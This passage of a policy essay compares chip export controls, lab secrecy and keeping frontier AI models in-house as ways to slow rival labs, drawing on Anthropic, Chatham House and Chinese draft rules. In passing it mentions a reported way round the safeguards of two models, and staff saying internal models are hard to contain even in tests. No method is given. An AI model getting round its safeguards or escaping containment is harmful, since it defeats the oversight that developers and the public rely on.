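Withholding publications does little to protect a lab's methods if employees talk or spies get in, so a lab may also vet its staff and limit what each team knows, as Aschenbrenner urged. These measures also make the lab's own work harder. A researcher who cannot ask what another team tried last month may repeat its failed experiment, and some good researchers will prefer an employer that trusts them more.

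A government can go further and make it illegal to share a technology abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule set such a limit for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Officials never enforced the limit, and the November 2026 rule that tightened access to chips also abolished it. But American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials were worried about the models' hacking skills and a reported way round their safeguards.

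American export law generally exempts published information, which weakens legal limits on sharing know-how. The law can stop a company from selling or handing over private information, but not from publishing it in a paper that anyone in Beijing can read. It can also treat explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California as an export, which would seriously burden labs that employ many foreign researchers.

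The most drastic restriction is to keep the strongest models in-house. Rivals then cannot learn from them what is possible or train on their answers, so this is the only one of these restrictions that also prevents distillation.

### The debate over unreleased models

Staff at two frontier labs are now discussing that option for safety reasons. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) wrote that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources described systems far more capable than any public model and very hard to contain, even in internal tests.

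*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can Ever Be Released* (Faisal, 2026) lists three options that staff are debating: using future frontier models only inside the company, selling narrower products with limited outside access, and ending the training of more powerful models. Neither company has announced such a plan. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, but that the company may slow down or hold models back.

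If a leading lab used its best model only internally, followers would lose access to it while the lab's own researchers could still use it, so the gap would probably widen. If the lab stopped training models, followers would have time to catch up. Releasing only narrower products would have an effect between these two. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. A follower can collect far fewer answers from a model with a few dozen vetted users than from one that anybody can rent.

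One lab acting alone cannot delay followers by much. If Anthropic held back a model and OpenAI or Google released an equally good one two months later, followers could study and distil that one instead, and Anthropic would have delayed them by two months at most. Results are also hard to hide. Because of the Axios report, rivals now know that much stronger systems exist, though not how the labs built them.

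### How the restrictions compare

The table compares chip controls with the two kinds of secrecy that labs can impose themselves. Its figure for the delay caused by chip controls is based on the premiums Chinese buyers paid in April and November 2026.

| | Chip controls | Silence and security | Keeping models in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to followers | Roughly three to nine months | Four months for o1's method, about a year for a typical industrial secret, unknown for methods nobody outside has noticed | Until another lab releases a similar model |
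| Main leaks | Smuggled and rented chips | Departing staff, spies, rediscovery | Stolen weights, staff, published results |
| Cost to the leaders | Lost sales for chipmakers, little for labs | Slower learning from one another | Lost income from customers |
| Cost to outside safety research | Less compute for testing at Chinese labs | Fewer details to check | No model to study |
| Followers affected | Mainly Chinese labs | All followers | All followers |

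A year's delay from a chip shortage hurts a lab much more than a year's delay from secrecy, because a shortage holds back everything the lab does, while keeping a method secret delays only the use of that method.

Mistakes are easier to correct with chip controls than with limits on publication. A government that allows too many chip sales cannot take the chips back, but those chips matter less over time. If a batch makes up 10% of a lab's compute and the lab's total compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, the batch's share falls to 3%. A lab cannot withdraw a method it has published, and followers keep the benefit until they would have found the method themselves. Too much restriction is easy to fix in both cases, since governments can lift controls and labs can publish later. But Graylin reports critics' objection that workarounds built by Chinese labs remain after the controls are lifted.

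Keeping models in-house would cost the leaders most, because they pay for chips by selling access to models. A lab that stopped selling its best ones would have to find the money elsewhere. But it would have more compute for research. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users in 2025, and moving that half to research would double its research compute, worth about three and a half months of progress at the growth rates used earlier. Investors might fund a lab without this income for a year or two, but probably not much longer.

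The public would also lose security improvements. Anthropic says that with Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Firefox would have kept those bugs for longer if Anthropic had not shared the model with anyone.

Secrecy also hinders outside safety researchers more than chip controls do. When OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons, it kept independent researchers from checking whether the model's reasoning was honest. If labs kept their best models in-house, outside researchers would have to study weaker ones and might miss dangers that appear only in the strongest. Labs could reduce this problem by letting government institutes and selected academics test unreleased models, though this would carry some risk of leaks.

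The complaint that chip controls harm safety at Chinese labs is weaker. Graylin found that these labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, so they would probably not use many extra chips for it. Anthropic points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. Publishing results takes no compute beyond what the tests themselves use.

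Export controls do nothing to Meta or xAI and little to Mistral in France, while secrecy affects all three. Secrecy is therefore the only one of these restrictions that helps a frontier lab against American competitors. But Meta's recovery after hiring dozens of researchers from frontier labs suggests that withholding research is a weak barrier against a rich rival in the same state if a lab has no control over departing staff.

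### Anthropic's case for acting on both

*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, makes the fullest argument for restricting chips and know-how together. It says that Chinese labs have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but are limited by compute. Anthropic argues that better methods do not solve this problem because they are "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Labs need chips both to find better methods and to benefit from them, and Anthropic expects this dependence to grow as AI systems take over more of the research.

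Anthropic gives two reasons why Chinese models are still only months behind. Chinese labs get American chips by smuggling them and by renting them abroad, and they use American models for distillation and for help with research. Anthropic therefore asks the government to close the gaps in chip controls, spend more on enforcement and tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. It also asks for a law that makes large-scale distillation clearly illegal and for rules that let American labs share information about it. Anthropic thinks these steps together might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

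The paper does not show the calculation behind that range, but a rough check is possible. It cites a study in which stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute at the frontier grows 9.9-fold a year, an 11-fold gap in chips gives a lead of about 12 and a half months, provided that both sides know the same methods and nobody distils. The gap in chips alone is therefore enough to produce the low end of the range. A 24-month lead would need a 98-fold gap in effective compute, so American methods would also have to be about nine times as efficient as Chinese ones. That is possible if AI-run research speeds up at the labs with the most chips, but current evidence does not show an efficiency gap that large.

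Anthropic would profit from nearly everything it recommends. Scarcer chips would weaken competitors that sell similar models for much less, and a law against distillation would protect its main product. Anthropic also wants the government to promote American AI abroad, which would help its sales. These interests don't make its reasoning wrong, and Liang and Lin Junyang describe the compute shortage similarly. But Anthropic treats know-how mainly as something that compute produces and followers steal. It says little about how often followers discover methods on their own, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done repeatedly.

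### The case against relying on chip controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published two weeks before Anthropic's paper, argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail because smugglers get round them and labs can improve their models through more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did. The paper adds that countries compete over how widely they use AI, and small, cheap models are often good enough for that. It also criticises Washington for changing course so often that allies cannot plan.

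The point about DeepSeek is less persuasive than it looks, because efficient methods also help labs with many chips. As RAND argues, if scarcity produced better research, small start-ups would lead the field instead of companies with more than $500 million worth of AI chips. The point about everyday use is stronger. A government that wants to stop another country from using AI in factories, offices or police forces gains little from a 12-month lead at the frontier, because last year's models can do much of that work.

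Chatham House instead wants to limit the compute available for training powerful models, check who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrict what users can ask those systems to do. This is closer to Anthropic's position than the title suggests, because both want controls on access to models as well as on chips. The November 2026 rule adds the kind of cloud check that Chatham House wanted.

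Another objection is that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Huawei gains customers without having to compete with Nvidia for them, and those customers help improve its software. Supporters of this view would rather keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. They can point to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of September 2023, whose 7-nanometre processor was well beyond what the controls were supposed to allow. Graylin mentions projections made for Congress that China could make an H200 equivalent in 2028.

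The Asia Society commentary replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, long before the controls, and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The country's leading chipmaker, SMIC, still pays an estimated 40% to 50% more than Taiwan's TSMC to make comparable chips, and the share of its chips that work is only about a third of TSMC's. An analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

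Both sides may be right. The controls have probably made Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, buy more from Huawei than they otherwise would, but Huawei can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia. Beijing's delays to H200 shipments also suggest that China would keep pushing for its own chips even if the controls were loosened. The risk for the United States is therefore long-term, because American controls would no longer affect China if it made enough good chips of its own. American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, when Western controls delayed the other side's technological progress but did not stop it.

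### China's draft controls on know-how

China has begun to restrict the export of its own know-how. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

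The exemption shows how little a state can do about know-how after publication. DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1 will stay available whatever Beijing decides. The controls could matter more for future work if companies publish less to avoid trouble or the government starts treating a major release as an export. In July, the heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models, although newspapers were already reporting that officials were considering limits.

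The draft is also slight evidence that know-how does not flow only from American labs to Chinese ones. Governments do not usually restrict the export of something they think foreigners already have, so Beijing evidently believes that Chinese labs know things worth protecting. But the draft may equally be a bargaining move in trade talks with Washington.

### Why scarce chips make secrets last longer

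Chip controls and secrecy can strengthen each other, because rebuilding a secret method takes experiments, which need chips. In the earlier example, a lab has ten ideas, only one of which works, and can test one each month. The table shows how long the lab needs on average to find the right idea, both with all its chips and with half as many, when each test takes twice as long.

| | Leader publishes the method | Leader keeps it secret |
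|---|---|---|
| All the chips | 1 month | 5.5 months |
| Half the chips | 2 months | 11 months |

Losing half its chips delays the lab by one month when the method is public and by five and a half months when it is secret. Secrecy delays the lab by four and a half months if it has plenty of chips and by nine months if it has half as many. If governments tighten chip controls while labs publish less, followers will therefore fall behind by more than the sum of the two separate delays.

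The effect is weaker where experiments need little compute, as was the case for about half the methods in Barnett's study. It is stronger for methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Restricting one input also increases the reward for getting the other illicitly. A lab that cannot buy chips has more reason to distil rivals' models or recruit their staff, while one that cannot learn rivals' methods has more reason to smuggle chips and search for the methods itself. This is a good argument for Anthropic's view that measures against only one of these routes will achieve less than hoped.

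### Whether the frontier itself slows

Chip controls mostly change who leads. When a Chinese company cannot buy an advanced chip, the manufacturer usually sells it to someone else, because demand is high everywhere. If American labs end up with the chips that traders offered for resale after the November rule, the controls could slightly speed up progress at the frontier. But they may also slow it slightly, since American labs learn from the methods that Chinese labs publish.

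Secrecy can slow progress at the frontier, because frontier labs also keep secrets from one another. Suppose three labs each find improvements that would make their methods 1.5 times as efficient in a year, and none of the improvements overlap. If the labs shared everything, all three would become about 3.4 times as efficient instead of 1.5 times. Real labs often find the same things, so the true loss is smaller. OpenAI's two flat years in pretraining, while Anthropic's models kept improving, may be an example of this loss. But labs invest in research partly because they can keep the results to themselves for a while, and they might spend less if every discovery became public immediately.

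Keeping models in-house would delay public access to them but would not necessarily slow the labs' development of new ones. Of the three courses under debate at Anthropic and OpenAI, only the third, an end to training more powerful models, would directly slow the frontier. How long a lab could stop without losing its lead depends on which competitor is following it. The follower in Gan's main scenario needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but would need only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. Chip controls can keep a Chinese follower at the slower pace, but they do not affect a rival in California with as many chips as the leader, so a frontier lab that wanted a long pause would need its American competitors to pause as well.
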